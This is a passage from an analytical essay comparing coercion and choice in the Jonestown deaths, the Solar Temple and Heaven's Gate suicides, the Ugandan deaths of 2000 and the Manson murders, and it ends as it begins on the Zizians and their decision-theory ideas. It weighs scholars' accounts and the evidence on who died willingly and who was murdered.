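In August 1977 *New West* magazine published the accounts of ten former members. *From Jones the Person to Jonestown the Community* (Maaga, 1998) describes the abuses they accused Jones of, which included making offenders box against stronger members. The article mainly hurried a move to Guyana that was already under way, though writers often treat it as the cause. The settlement had grown from about 50 people early that year to more than 400 by April. Tax officials were also looking into the Temple's income. About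 600 people went that summer, before the settlement was ready for them, and Jones never returned to the United States.

Jonestown was about 150 miles from Guyana's capital, Georgetown, and depended on shortwave radio. Its leaders screened incoming mail and kept residents' passports. Eleven people escaped on the morning of the deaths by walking some 30 miles to safety, but two teenage boys who had run away earlier came back in shackles. Leaving was also harder for some members than for others. Maaga notes that the educated white members usually had families and money to go back to, while many Black members from poor city districts had neither and saw Jonestown as an improvement. Some people may therefore have stayed by choice.

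The leaders considered letting people leave. Eugene Chaikin, a lawyer in the settlement, suggested that sending discontented residents home would leave more food and fewer troublemakers. Carolyn Layton replied that many of the old people, whose pensions supported Jonestown, would probably stay, but that "the breakdown in structure would have terrible consequences" for discipline. The leaders sided with her, and by November 1978 the medical staff were apparently keeping Chaikin sedated.

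### The custody case and the Concerned Relatives

John Victor Stoen was born in 1972 to Grace Stoen, whose husband, Tim, was Jones's chief lawyer. Tim signed a statement that Jones was the father. After Grace and Tim both left the Temple, they went to court to get the boy back, and in September 1977 their lawyer brought legal papers to Jonestown. Residents tore the papers down, and a Guyanese court ordered Jones's arrest. Jones then staged the six-day alert, during which residents stood around the settlement with farm tools, expecting soldiers. He told his wife, Marceline, by radio that they would all kill themselves. Wessinger describes her frantically asking officials to promise that nobody would attack.

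Carolyn Layton wrote that if the community lost this child, "it would be number one in a series of similar attempts". The dispute had become a test of whether the community could keep any of its members. Jones may also have learned that threatening mass death made officials listen.

The Stoens joined other former members and worried families in a group called the Concerned Relatives, which lobbied Congress and gave stories to the press. Tim Stoen filed lawsuits seeking more than $56 million, and at least one father planned a kidnapping. The group's claims about passports and mail were true, but some of its other claims were wrong. One member said Jonestown was stockpiling illegal weapons; investigators later found only about thirty guns there.

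Because of this campaign, a person who left might now testify, sue or help bring in the authorities, so leaders treated a wish to go home as help for the enemy. Residents had to report critical remarks. Moore tells of an eleven-year-old boy who revealed that his father had found a way out. The father was sent to a punishment work crew, and the boy got better housing. At a meeting in April 1978, residents took turns describing how they would torture hostile relatives. Moore thinks they were proving their loyalty and did not mean it, but saying such things must have made it harder to go home to those relatives.

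The two sides also frightened each other. In March 1978 a resident, Pam Moton, wrote to every member of Congress that it was "better even to die than to be constantly harassed". The Concerned Relatives were alarmed and attached her letter to a list of accusations they published in April. Jonestown responded with a two-day emergency, and Harriet Tropp, one of its leaders, declared over the radio that residents were willing to die.

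### What the rehearsals did

Residents called many emergencies "white nights". Moore counts only those in which residents said they would die for the cause and prepared to take poison, and finds about six between September 1977 and October 1978. Some had minor causes. The one on 16 February 1978, for example, began because the government had given the settlement's doctor a temporary licence instead of a permanent one.

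A resident named Edith Roller described that day in her journal. The meeting lasted from six in the morning until half past ten at night. People discussed moving to the Soviet Union, fighting and going on hunger strike, until Jones declared that suicide was the only option left. He let people object, but anyone who did had to drink first. Roller doubted that the drink was poison and thought the crisis too small to die for, but she stayed in line. When Jones announced that it had been a test, she was sorry that she would still have to do her extra chores.

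In rehearsals like this, residents learned what Jones would say, where to stand and that the children would be included, so very little about the final meeting was new to them. Moore thinks the deaths would have been "unthinkable" without the rehearsals.

Rehearsals also exposed dissenters, who had to identify themselves in front of the whole community and then answer questions that implied they were cowards or traitors. Most people kept quiet, which hid their doubts from Jones and from each other. Tish Leroy, a Temple accountant, told Jones privately that she would say yes for the good of the group, "but my mind will scream 'no' till my dying breath".

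The tests did not always strengthen loyalty. After one test in the summer of 1978, Dick Tropp, Harriet's brother, warned Jones that educated residents felt deceived and were coming to see the white nights as a ritual. A resident could join the line without having decided to die because, as Jones's son Stephan told Maaga, people were used to his father giving wild orders and cancelling them later.

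### Ryan's visit and the airstrip murders

The two aides who left in 1978, Deborah Layton in May and Teri Buford in October, had helped run the Temple's foreign bank accounts. Layton said in a sworn statement that there were plans to kill anyone who refused to commit suicide. Maaga thinks their departures hit the women who ran Jonestown especially hard. Layton had a similar background to theirs, so they could see from her departure that they could leave too, and from the community's hatred of her how they would be regarded if they did.

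In September Mark Lane, a lawyer known for conspiracy theories about the Kennedy and King assassinations, told residents that American agencies were plotting to destroy them. Charles Garry, the Temple's main lawyer, had found no evidence of a plot and advised Jones to open the settlement to outsiders, but Jones preferred Lane's account. Moore argues that Lane's claims first raised hopes, because residents thought the truth would finally come out, and that these hopes made the next setback worse.

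A visit from Leo Ryan, a California congressman, dealt the Temple a blow. Ryan presented his trip as a neutral inquiry, but *Gone From the Promised Land* (Hall, 1987) shows that he had planned it with the Concerned Relatives. Tim Carter, a Temple member who pretended to defect, reported that the Relatives expected Jones to overreact. If Jones kept Ryan out, they could create a media scandal, and if he let Ryan in, some residents would leave. More than 800 residents signed a resolution against the visit. Jones gave in only after Ryan had set out anyway.

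The first evening, 17 November, went well, and residents cheered when Ryan said that some of them thought Jonestown was the best thing that had ever happened to them. The next day, about sixteen of the roughly one thousand residents asked to leave with him. Ryan told Jones that his report would be broadly positive, and would have been even if 200 had wanted to go, but Jones said, "I have failed."

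Maaga attributes this reaction to who was leaving. The Parks family practically ran the clinic and had followed Jones since Indiana, and Jim Bogue managed the farm. Jones offered the Parkses $5,000 if they would wait and travel a few days later, so he seems to have minded their leaving with his enemies more than their leaving at all.

A resident then attacked Ryan with a knife but did not injure him. Ryan's party hurried to the airstrip, where gunmen from Jonestown killed Ryan, three journalists and Patricia Parks. In *The Last To Die*, Moore (1985) concludes that Jones had sent Deborah Layton's brother Larry, posing as a defector, to bring down Ryan's plane, and that Jones added the gunmen when he learned there would be two planes. Moore based this on conflicting accounts and admits to some guesswork.

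The murders removed the remaining alternatives, or at least let Jones claim they had. At the final meeting, Christine Miller, a sixty-year-old resident, asked whether the group could still move to the Soviet Union. Jones said the Soviets would not take them now. He said of Ryan, "as far as I am concerned, I killed him", and warned that soldiers would torture any survivors. Most residents had nothing to do with the shooting, but Jones spoke as if they would all be punished for it.

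Miller also argued that too few people had left to justify so many deaths, and that the babies deserved to live. Others shouted at her. Jim McElvane, a respected Black leader who had arrived two days earlier, told her she was alive only because of Jones. Maaga wonders whether Miller might have prevailed if McElvane had not intervened. Nobody can know, but she was arguing alone before people who had spent months learning not to support an objector.

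### Suicide or murder

Of the 909 people who died at Jonestown, 304 were under eighteen. Adults gave the poison to children first. Skip Roberts, a senior Guyanese police officer, thought Jones had chosen this order because few parents would want to live after their children died. Roberts counted the children as murder victims.

The evidence on whether the adults died willingly is mixed. Armed guards surrounded the meeting, although they later took the poison themselves. Guyana's chief pathologist reported that at least 70 of the dead had received injections. A 76-year-old woman slept through the deaths and then found that her sister and other old people in their cabin had died by injection. If all 70 were unwilling adults, at least 374 people, or 41 percent of the dead, were murdered, counting the children. But some of the 70 may have been children, and a few adults seem to have chosen injection.

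Survivors gave differing accounts of how willingly people died. Odell Rhodes said that most died "more or less willingly", but he also saw nurses force a girl who resisted. Stanley Clayton said Jones pulled reluctant people forward. Grover Davis, who was 79 and hid in a ditch, heard nobody refuse. Doctors could not settle the matter because they performed only seven autopsies.

Several people thank Jones on the recording of the final meeting, and one woman calls the deaths something to rejoice about. This is good evidence that some adults were willing, but much weaker evidence about those who said nothing, since Leroy's letter shows how far a resident's public behaviour could differ from her private opinion. All the young children and some of the adults were murdered, and other adults killed themselves, but nobody can say how many adults died each way.

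### Three explanations

Three explanations each fit some of the events better than others. Hall proposes a model of escalating conflict, Maaga emphasizes the inner circle's loyalty and despair, and Reiterman and Jacobs hold that Jones was in control.

| Event | Conflict with opponents (Hall) | Inner circle's loyalty and despair (Maaga) | Jones's coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First talk of suicide, 1973 | Poor fit: the organised campaign came later | Poor fit: those who left held no important posts | Good fit: Jones raised the idea |
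| Six-day alert, September 1977 | Good fit: a lawyer had come about the boy | Partial fit: leaders said they were ready to die | Good fit: Jones faked an attack |
| Rehearsal, February 1978 | Poor fit: the cause was a medical licence | Partial fit: leaders took part | Good fit: objectors had to go first |
| Departures with Ryan | Good fit: his visit made them possible | Good fit: key members were leaving | Partial fit: Jones bargained, then let them go |
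| Final meeting | Partial fit: Jones blamed his enemies | Good fit: trusted members answered Miller and organised the crowd | Good fit: guards and threats of torture |

Hall objects that accounts centred on Jones rely too much on the Concerned Relatives, who had a strong motive to deny responsibility afterwards. The objection is fair, and the group's conflict with the relatives best explains why the deaths happened in November 1978. The conflict explains less well why Jonestown responded to pressure by planning to die, since Jones had suggested this years before the relatives organised.

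In Maaga's account, the leaders could have carried on, closed the settlement or replaced Jones. They were too exhausted to carry on, and closing Jonestown would have been treason. In July 1978 a resident answered a question about how she would react if Jones died, and Maaga thinks the question may have been a way to test opinion about a successor. Collective death, in her account, let the leaders stop without betraying anyone. Annie Moore's letters support part of this. In one, which Maaga dates to the spring of 1978, Moore wrote that she did not expect people to line up to die, and that a small group would have to kill most of them secretly. But she was writing to Jones and added that she would do whatever he expected, so she was helping him plan rather than taking over the decision.

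Stephan Jones thinks the coercion was mainly emotional, and that people feared looking like traitors more than being shot. Events in Georgetown support this view. About eighty members were there that day, including Stephan and the rest of the basketball team, who had already refused an order to return to Jonestown. When word of the suicides came by radio, along with an order to kill the Concerned Relatives at their hotel, one woman killed her three children and herself. The others did not kill themselves or the relatives. They had the same leader and enemies as the people at Jonestown, and many had lived through the same rehearsals, but they were away from Jim Jones and the crowd.

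## Mass suicide without a siege: the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate

The deaths at Jonestown followed a congressman's visit, and those at Waco followed a siege. Nobody was about to raid the Solar Temple in October 1994 or Heaven's Gate in March 1997, so the causes of the deaths in those two groups must have been mostly internal.

### The Solar Temple's decline

Joseph Di Mambro, a French jeweller with a history of fraud and bad cheques, set up an esoteric foundation in Geneva in 1978. A few years later he recruited Luc Jouret, a Belgian homeopathic doctor and gifted speaker, to represent the group in public. Mayer worked as a historian on the Swiss police inquiry and used its tapes and computer files in *Our terrestrial journey is coming to an end* (1999). He puts the Solar Temple's peak at 442 members, in January 1989, most of them in France, Switzerland and Canada.

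At that time the group was planning to survive the apocalypse. It set up a refuge in Quebec and in 1986 published two volumes on living through the disasters it expected, with advice on storing food and a first-aid manual. Mayer finds nothing suicidal in them.

Many members trusted Di Mambro because they had seen spiritual "Masters" appear during his ceremonies. Tony Dutoit, a member, had built the equipment that produced these apparitions. Around 1990 Di Mambro's son Elie discovered the trick and talked about it openly, and fifteen people left. Some donors had given hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, expecting the group to build rural refuges, and now wanted their money back. More French members resigned in 1993 after learning that Di Mambro had spent donations on his own home. That December a Swiss officer of the order warned him by letter that members were calling the apparitions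 fake. The officer had begun to suspect the same but promised to keep working for the mission. He was murdered in October 1994, when he was about to leave the farm where he lived with other members.

Di Mambro began to speak of a "transit" in 1990 or 1991, around the time his son exposed him. Most members who heard about it didn't think he meant death. Some expected a flying saucer to rescue them, and others thought they would move away from Geneva. One member who asked for an explanation was told that everyone would leave together and wouldn't notice it happening. Di Mambro also told members to be ready at any hour, which helps explain why some stopped what they were doing and left when the call came.

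### Murder and suicide in 1994

The first to die were Tony Dutoit, his wife Nicki and their three-month-old son. Other members murdered them in Morin Heights, Quebec, on 30 September 1994. Tony had been telling members how he made the apparitions. According to Wessinger, the baby was another reason for the murders. Di Mambro was raising his own twelve-year-old daughter, Emmanuelle, as a messiah, and he had told Nicki not to have children. The couple moved to Quebec and had a son anyway, naming him Christopher Emmanuel, and Di Mambro decided that the boy was the Antichrist. As in Aum Shinrikyo's first murder, one victim knew a damaging secret, and the group also had a grander, religious reason to kill.

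The killers flew back to Switzerland. Within a week, 48 people, including four children and three teenagers, had died at two sites there, and two more members had died in Quebec, bringing Mayer's total to 53. A Swiss magistrate, working with a total of 52, concluded that only 15 were true suicides, that other members had killed 30 people who thought they were attending a ritual, and that seven had died as "traitors". On these figures, 37 of the 52 were murdered. Mayer is more cautious about the 30, because some may have agreed to let others kill them, and nobody can know how many understood beforehand what "departure" meant.

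The leaders seem to have fixed the date late. On 24 September they held a meeting of about a hundred people to launch a successor organisation, and one participant wrote of a "New Alliance" in a notebook. Di Mambro's wife, Jocelyne, knew about the plan to die but had drafted monthly instructions for members up to May 1995. Mayer thinks the leaders wanted to leave a following behind. An outside observer would have seen a group planning for the next year.

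### Introvigne and Mayer's four factors

*Occult Masters and the Temple of Doom* (Introvigne and Mayer, 2002) attributes the deaths to a combination of apocalyptic ideology, perceived opposition from outside, dissent within the group, and the leaders' crumbling charisma. This account extends Wessinger's idea of a "fragile" group, which turns to violence to save a failing goal.

The Solar Temple faced real but slight opposition. A former member denounced the group in Martinique in late 1992. In March 1993 Quebec police arrested two members over an illegal purchase of three guns with silencers, and a court later gave them and Jouret a year's unsupervised probation and a small fine. French officials then delayed renewing Jocelyne Di Mambro's passport. On 25 August 1994 her lawyer wrote that the delay was connected to a criminal investigation. Five days later someone at the group's Swiss chalets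 wrote a letter accusing the French interior minister of destroying the order.

The French police were looking into Di Mambro's unexplained money transfers, but the later inquiry found no sign that anyone still had the group under surveillance. A text on Jocelyne's computer nevertheless described bugged cars and hidden cameras and called the group's police file "the hottest on the planet". CDAMM's *Order of the Solar Temple*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, reports that the leaders compared their treatment with the siege at Waco. They also envied the attention Waco received. On a tape from spring 1994, Jouret says that Waco "beat us to the punch", and Di Mambro promises something more spectacular.

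The timing suggests that the leaders' idea did not originate as a response to opposition. The earliest known text explaining the departure existed by February 1993, the month Quebec police opened their investigation. Mayer thinks the leaders already had the plan in mind, because members were trying to buy guns. Survivalists might want guns for other reasons, but Di Mambro had been talking about transit for at least two years by then.

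Dissent and failing charisma fit the timing better. The group had held apocalyptic beliefs throughout the 1980s without harming anyone, but the talk of leaving the planet began as members found out about the fraud. Mayer also considers internal dissent the root of the decision. The two factors are hard to separate because people left when they stopped believing in Di Mambro, and each departure gave the rest another reason to doubt him. Di Mambro also had kidney failure and diabetes, and thought he had cancer. Wessinger believes that in better circumstances the group could have kept working peacefully for a new age.

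Introvigne and Mayer reject three other explanations, which Bromley and Melton summarise. Anti-cult organisations blamed brainwashing, but members of the Quebec commune voted Jouret out as their leader in 1987, and many others resigned or demanded refunds. Some of the press thought the order was a business disguised as a religion. That does not easily explain why Di Mambro killed himself, and Mayer thinks he believed in his mission to the end, despite the fraud. Some academics pointed to psychological illness, but one man's illness cannot easily explain why a core group prepared for more than a year. Official reports in France and Belgium nevertheless adopted the anti-cult view after the deaths.

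These objections are persuasive, but the four factors better explain why the leaders decided to die than why thirty other people died with them. If the magistrate was right, those thirty died because people they trusted had deceived them. A theory centred on manipulation explains that more directly, even if "brainwashing" is the wrong word.

### Why members died after the leaders

In December 1995 sixteen more members, three of them children, died in a forest near Grenoble in France. Two of the dead, a French police officer and an immigration inspector, had apparently killed the other fourteen. Investigators found no trace of outside killers, even in the snow, though some journalists suspected their involvement.

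Swiss police interviewed surviving members. Several were troubled by the way their friends had died, yet some said they would have joined them if the leaders had asked, and a few were disappointed that nobody had invited them. The survivors soon persuaded themselves that the dead had sacrificed their lives to open the way for others. The leaders' farewell manifesto had encouraged this belief by promising to welcome anyone "worthy of joining us". The belief also spared survivors from concluding that their friends had been murderers or had died for nothing.

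Five Solar Temple members died in Quebec in March 1997. Three teenagers in the family circle did not take part. In a letter to newspapers, the five doubted that anyone was left to follow them. Mayer cannot say how much hostile press coverage contributed to these later deaths.

### Heaven's Gate from the 1970s to 1997

Marshall Applewhite, a music professor who had lost two university posts, met Bonnie Nettles, a nurse, in Houston in 1972. They came to believe they were the two witnesses in the Book of Revelation, who are killed and then raised from the dead. They expected a spacecraft to then carry them and their followers to heaven, which they called the Next Level. In September 1975, more than thirty people left their homes and jobs after a single meeting in Waldport, Oregon, and the story made national news.

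The sociologists Robert Balch and David Taylor joined that year, posing as recruits, and stayed for two months, writing their notes in toilet cubicles. Cornwell (1997) reports in *Fieldwork with Bo, Peep and their lost sheep* that Balch found people joined voluntarily and that the group didn't welcome anyone who needed persuading. The group did little indoctrination at this stage. Followers travelled in pairs, begged for food and petrol, and rarely saw their leaders, who were in hiding. Many drifted away. Their fieldwork is good evidence of how people joined, but Balch and Taylor left before the group became strict, and Balch stopped following it in the early 1980s.

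In 1976 Nettles and Applewhite stopped recruiting and took fewer than a hundred followers to a camp in Wyoming, where they turned the movement into a "class". *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) describes a life with rules for almost everything, down to the diameter of a pancake. Students reported to a central post every twelve minutes in case the leaders needed something. They took new names, went for long periods without speaking, and discussed their lapses in "slippage meetings". The leaders asked doubters to leave and gave them money to do so. By the end of 1978, according to Wessinger, about 48 members remained. They were not prisoners, and in 1983 many of them turned up at their parents' homes for Mother's Day, stayed two weeks, and then returned to the group.

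Nettles died of cancer in June 1985. *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides* (Balch and Taylor, 2002) points out that until then the leaders had taught that people could enter heaven only in a living body. Members thought their discipline was physically changing them, as a caterpillar changes into a butterfly. But Nettles had left a body behind, and Applewhite began to teach that members were growing a second body alongside the human one, and later that the human body was a container they would have to discard. Nettles's death removed the belief that had ruled out suicide, though it didn't lead directly to the suicides twelve years later.

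Several long-standing members left over the next few years. One of them, Dick Joslyn, had concluded that the spacecraft would never come. By 1993 only about 25 people remained, and the group began advertising for recruits again. In 1994 Applewhite told his followers that they might have to kill their bodies and asked what they thought. In 1995 the group posted statements online that drew ridicule, which it described as the signal to begin preparing to leave. Astronomers had discovered the Hale-Bopp comet earlier that year. Rumours later spread that a spacecraft was following it, and members concluded that Nettles was on board.

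In late March 1997 Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented house at Rancho Santa Fe, California. All were adults, and the oldest was 72. Thirty of the followers had first joined in the 1970s.

### Choice or manipulation

The physical evidence suggests that nobody forced the Heaven's Gate members to die. The sociologists Balch and Taylor note that investigators found no signs of a struggle, and that members looked excited in their farewell videos. *Anatomy of a mass suicide* (Salon, 2014), an extract from a book by the religion scholar Benjamin Zeller, quotes their conclusion that members died "willingly, even enthusiastically" because suicide made sense within their beliefs. Balch and Taylor say that the departure of less committed members and a belief in a conspiracy against the group, among other conditions, prepared members for suicide. The more immediate causes they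 list are Applewhite's age, the end of recruiting, the comet and Easter.

Heaven's Gate members defined suicide as rejecting the Next Level when it was offered, so by their definition staying behind was suicide. One follower, known as Glnody, wrote that once Applewhite had gone there would be "nothing left here on the face of the Earth for me".

The sociologist Janja Lalich reads the same statement as a sign of dependence. In her theory of "bounded choice", a charismatic leader, a belief system that explains everything, formal rules and peer pressure reinforce one another and shut out any evidence that might contradict the group. Nettles and Applewhite often told followers to decide for themselves while making it obvious which answer they wanted. Lalich calls this an "illusion of choice". In her view, fully committed members had no real choice because they could no longer imagine life outside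 the group.

Zeller replies that several members left after the group began considering suicide, one of them only weeks before the deaths. This is strong evidence that people could leave, but weaker evidence about those who stayed, because nearly everyone who could imagine another life had left over the previous twenty years. Lalich's theory has a different weakness, which is that no number of departures could count against it. The theory applies only to the most committed members, and the clearest sign of that commitment is staying.

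The farewell videos are also weaker evidence than they seem. Members made them for the public and in each other's company, and at Jonestown Tish Leroy's private letter revealed doubts that she had hidden in public. Still, Heaven's Gate members knew what they were planning, had years to think about it, and could have walked out, which makes coercion very unlikely. But they may not have judged the matter independently, because they had trained themselves not to. Glnody listed learning not to trust "our own individual judgment" among the group's achievements.

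The timing of their deaths is harder to explain. Wessinger stresses that Applewhite was 65, had severe heart disease, and taught that people could reach heaven only through a living representative. He could therefore have no successor. Zeller objects that the group had survived Nettles's death and that a senior student could have taken over. But Applewhite was still there to lead when Nettles died, and his teaching left nobody to lead after him. Zeller is right, though, that believers could adapt, because a few former members still held to the faith fifteen years later.

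Zeller argues that the absence of a confrontation helped lead Heaven's Gate to suicide, which reverses the usual argument. Members had expected the government to kill them and so free their souls, and when no attack came, they decided to kill themselves. In 1995 they bought seven guns, perhaps hoping to provoke a raid, but felt uncomfortable with them and put them in storage. This helps explain why they considered suicide at all, but not why they chose 1997, after two decades without an attack. Zeller accepts that no single argument can explain the timing.

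### Coercion, secrecy and outside pressure

The Solar Temple killed children and critics, while no children died with Heaven's Gate and the group did not attack its former members. One reason may be that departures threatened the Solar Temple more. Its former members wanted large sums of money back and knew how Di Mambro had faked appearances of the Masters. Heaven's Gate paid doubters to leave, and they usually remained believers.

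Heaven's Gate concealed its members' names and whereabouts from relatives and reporters for years, but Applewhite discussed suicide with his followers long before it happened. The Solar Temple advertised public lectures while its leaders hid the meaning of "transit" from most members. Keeping the plan from members was much more dangerous than hiding from outsiders, because people cannot refuse to take part in a plan they don't know about.

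Heaven's Gate faced even less opposition than the Solar Temple. According to Chryssides's *Approaching Heaven's Gate*, the group had not featured in anti-cult literature, and few people had heard of it before the deaths. Its troubles were limited to hecklers, mocking news reports, and neighbours in Texas who vandalised a house because they took the members for Satanists. Applewhite decided that the press coverage of 1975 had fulfilled the prophecy of his assassination. The leaders of both groups treated fairly minor setbacks as proof that the world had rejected them. But almost every new religion meets with ridicule, so ridicule alone can't explain why these two ended in death.

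Introvigne and Mayer find that members of the Solar Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Peoples Temple all believed that they belonged to another realm, were becoming more estranged from this one, faced a powerful conspiracy, and no longer had to obey society's rules. The first three beliefs fit Heaven's Gate well, but the last fits less well, since in its final months the group was running a web-design business and keeping its guns in storage.

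### The Ugandan deaths of March 2000

The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God may have had more in common with the Solar Temple than with Heaven's Gate. In both the Movement and the Solar Temple, members who had given up money or property were asking for it back, and some of those who complained died before the main group. Little else is certain, and nobody has established how many people chose to die or how many knew what the leaders were planning. Research has continued since Bromley and Melton set the case aside. *Beyond Brainwashing* (Moore 2018) lists field notes by Mayer from 2001 and a longer study from 2011. The disappearance of the complainers is enough to make "mass suicide" a doubtful name for what happened.

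## Small groups whose members killed: the Manson Family and the Zizians

The leaders of the Solar Temple and the Ugandan movement died or disappeared, so no court could establish what they had told their followers to do. Charles Manson stood trial, and in January 1971 a Los Angeles jury convicted him of seven murders that other people had carried out. He did not go to the first house on the night of the killings there, and he left the second before anyone died. Prosecutors and reporters link the Zizians to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, but it is not clear that anyone gave orders.

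### From Spahn Ranch to the first murder

Manson was 32 when he left prison in March 1967, having spent more than half his life in institutions. He gathered followers in San Francisco, most of them young women. By late 1968 a few dozen people were living with him at Spahn Ranch, a run-down film set outside Los Angeles. Hollywood was less than an hour away, so their isolation was more social than physical. Former members described living without clocks or newspapers and learning about the outside world mostly from Manson.

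Manson handed out LSD and, by several accounts, took less than the others. He also decided who slept with whom, and used the women to attract bikers he wanted as protection. Patricia Krenwinkel, who took part in both nights of killing in August 1969, has told a parole board that he beat her and that she left twice, but others brought her back.

The group lived partly on stolen cars and credit cards. Members also went "creepy-crawling", their term for entering houses at night while the residents slept, moving things around and leaving. This taught them to break into occupied homes when Manson told them to, though nobody has shown that he meant it as training for murder.

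The violence became serious in July 1969, when Manson shot Bernard Crowe, a drug dealer whom his follower Charles "Tex" Watson had cheated. Manson wrongly believed that he had killed a member of the Black Panthers. Later that month he sent Bobby Beausoleil, Susan Atkins and Mary Brunner to get money from Gary Hinman, a musician they knew. When Hinman said he had none, Manson arrived and cut his face with a sword. Beausoleil stabbed Hinman to death about two days later, and the killers wrote "political piggy" on the wall in his blood. It is disputed whether Manson ordered the killing. Beausoleil has given several accounts, and in some of them Manson told him only that Beausoleil knew what to do.

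### Instructions on the two nights

On the evening of 8 August, Manson told Linda Kasabian to fetch a knife, a change of clothes and her driving licence, and to do whatever Watson said. She had been at the ranch for about five weeks and later testified that she expected another creepy-crawl. Manson gave Atkins and Krenwinkel similar orders. Watson wrote in a 1978 memoir that Manson told him to go to the house where the record producer Terry Melcher used to live and kill everyone there as gruesomely as he could. According to Kasabian, Manson also told the women to leave a sign, "something witchy".

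Manson had chosen the house and put Watson in charge, but he doesn't seem to have known who would be there. Watson made the remaining decisions. He cut the telephone line, shot an eighteen-year-old visitor in the driveway, posted Kasabian outside as a lookout and let the others in. They killed the actress Sharon Tate, who was heavily pregnant, and three of her friends.

Manson was more closely involved the next night. Kasabian testified that he called the first killings too messy and said he would show his followers how to do it. He picked a house, tied up Leno and Rosemary LaBianca, came out, and sent in Watson, Krenwinkel and Leslie Van Houten. He then drove off with the others.

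| Target | What Manson did or reportedly said | What followers did |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Hinman, July | Sent three people for money and cut Hinman's face; an order to kill is disputed | Beausoleil killed him |
| Tate house, 9 August | Chose the house, put Watson in charge, told the women to obey him | Watson directed the attack; five people died |
| LaBianca house, 10 August | Chose the house, tied up the couple, picked the killers | Three followers killed both |
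| An actor in Venice, California, the same night | Told Kasabian, Atkins and Steve Grogan to kill him | Kasabian knocked on the wrong door on purpose; nobody died |

Members killed once more that August. The victim was Donald Shea, a ranch hand whom Manson suspected of helping to get the group evicted.

### How a jury could convict an absent man

California law treats people who encourage or assist a killing as guilty of it, even if they were somewhere else. Under its conspiracy law, when people agree to commit a crime and at least one of them acts on the agreement, each is responsible for what the others do to carry it out. The prosecutor, Vincent Bugliosi, therefore had to show that Manson had agreed to the murders or intentionally encouraged them, not that he had stabbed anyone.

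No physical evidence placed Manson at the Tate house that night, so the case against him depended heavily on Kasabian, who testified in return for immunity. California does not allow a conviction on an accomplice's word alone, so Bugliosi supported her testimony with other witnesses, including Juan Flynn, a ranch hand who said Manson had claimed responsibility for the killings. An appeal court upheld Manson's convictions in 1976. By then, another jury had convicted him of murdering Hinman and Shea.

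Preaching violence would not have been enough to convict Manson. Two months before the Tate murders, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* that the state may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That protection usually covers a general teaching that some people deserve to die, but not an instruction to commit a particular murder.

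### Three theories of the motive

Bugliosi argued that Manson wanted to start a race war by making the murders look like the work of Black militants. Manson called this war "Helter Skelter", after a Beatles song, and preached that Black Americans would win it and then hand power to him and his followers, who would have been hiding in the desert. Several former associates, including Paul Watkins and Brooks Poston, testified that Manson had taught this for months. The killers wrote a misspelled "Helter Skelter" on the LaBiancas' refrigerator, and Kasabian said that Manson had her leave Rosemary LaBianca's wallet where he hoped a Black person would find it and use the credit cards. This is good evidence that Manson preached the prophecy and that some of his followers had it in mind, but weaker evidence that he believed it.

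Under the copycat theory, the killers imitated Hinman's murder so that the police would think they had the wrong man in Beausoleil, who had been arrested on 6 August while driving Hinman's car. The timing and the writing in blood fit this theory. But the main testimony for it came from Atkins, Krenwinkel and Van Houten after their convictions, when they were trying to save Manson by blaming the plan on Kasabian. Krenwinkel and Van Houten later disowned that testimony. The theory could still be right and Manson could still be guilty, since he too had reasons to want Beausoleil free, including what Beausoleil might tell the police.

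Other writers point to drugs and personal grievance as motives. The shooting of Crowe was about drug money, and Beausoleil has said he went to Hinman's house over a bad batch of mescaline. There is little evidence that anyone at the Tate house owed the group anything. Melcher had declined to give Manson a recording contract, which may explain the choice of house. But Manson knew Melcher had moved out, and the grievance does not explain the LaBianca murders.

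The journalist Tom O'Neill spent twenty years on the case and published *Chaos*, written with Dan Piepenbring, in 2019. Melcher had testified that he last saw Manson in May 1969, but O'Neill found notes in Bugliosi's handwriting of an interview in which a biker from the ranch described Melcher visiting Manson after the murders. Melcher denied this. If the biker was right, an important witness testified falsely and the prosecutor had reason to know it. O'Neill also asked why the authorities kept releasing Manson when he broke his parole. He looked into a possible link to the CIA's research on mind control, but says he could not prove one.

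His findings undermine Bugliosi's reliability and the tidy story in Bugliosi's bestseller *Helter Skelter* (1974). They do much less to weaken the evidence that Manson gave instructions, because Kasabian, Atkins, Watson and Krenwinkel all described such instructions at some point. Motives may also have differed from person to person. Manson could have wanted to help Beausoleil and frighten Melcher while telling his followers that they were starting a war.

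### What the participants say now

Van Houten, who was 19, has told parole boards that she wanted to go on the second night because her friends had gone on the first. Watson handed her a knife and told her to do something, and she stabbed Rosemary LaBianca more than a dozen times. At a 2017 hearing she accepted responsibility for the whole crime, including for letting Manson control her. Governor Gavin Newsom blocked her release, saying she still had not adequately explained how she came to take part. In May 2023 a California appeals court found no evidence to support his reasons, and she left prison that July after more than fifty years.

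A parole board recommended Krenwinkel's release in 2022 and again in May 2025. Newsom reversed both decisions, largely because he thought she lacked insight into her part in the crimes.

The women had incentives that may have shaped these statements. At the trial they had reason to protect Manson. Parole boards want prisoners to accept responsibility, so anyone who says "he made me do it" risks staying in prison. California boards must also consider whether a prisoner was abused by a partner, which gives some of the women a reason to stress Manson's violence. Still, the women have described both his orders and their own willingness, and the two are compatible. Van Houten obeyed Manson, and she had also hoped he would choose her.

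### The Zizians' ideas

Critics named the Zizians after Jack LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who blogged as "Ziz". LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Several members had worked or interned at technology or trading firms. Many had met through the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and in the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

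LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on such problems but fell out with two of the community's institutions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. She and her associates accused both organizations of misusing donations, discriminating against transgender women and ignoring animals. The Zizians were strict vegans who considered eating meat a grave wrong. They also thought the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and conflicting values.

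One of their central ideas came from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk, proposed timeless decision theory, in which people choose as though their choice also determines what anyone who can predict them will expect. If a blackmailer can tell in advance who will pay, someone who always refuses will receive no threats. Refusing is therefore the best policy, even though paying might be cheaper once a threat has arrived. LaSota's circle took the theory to require them to resolutely resist anything they considered blackmail or a moral wrong.

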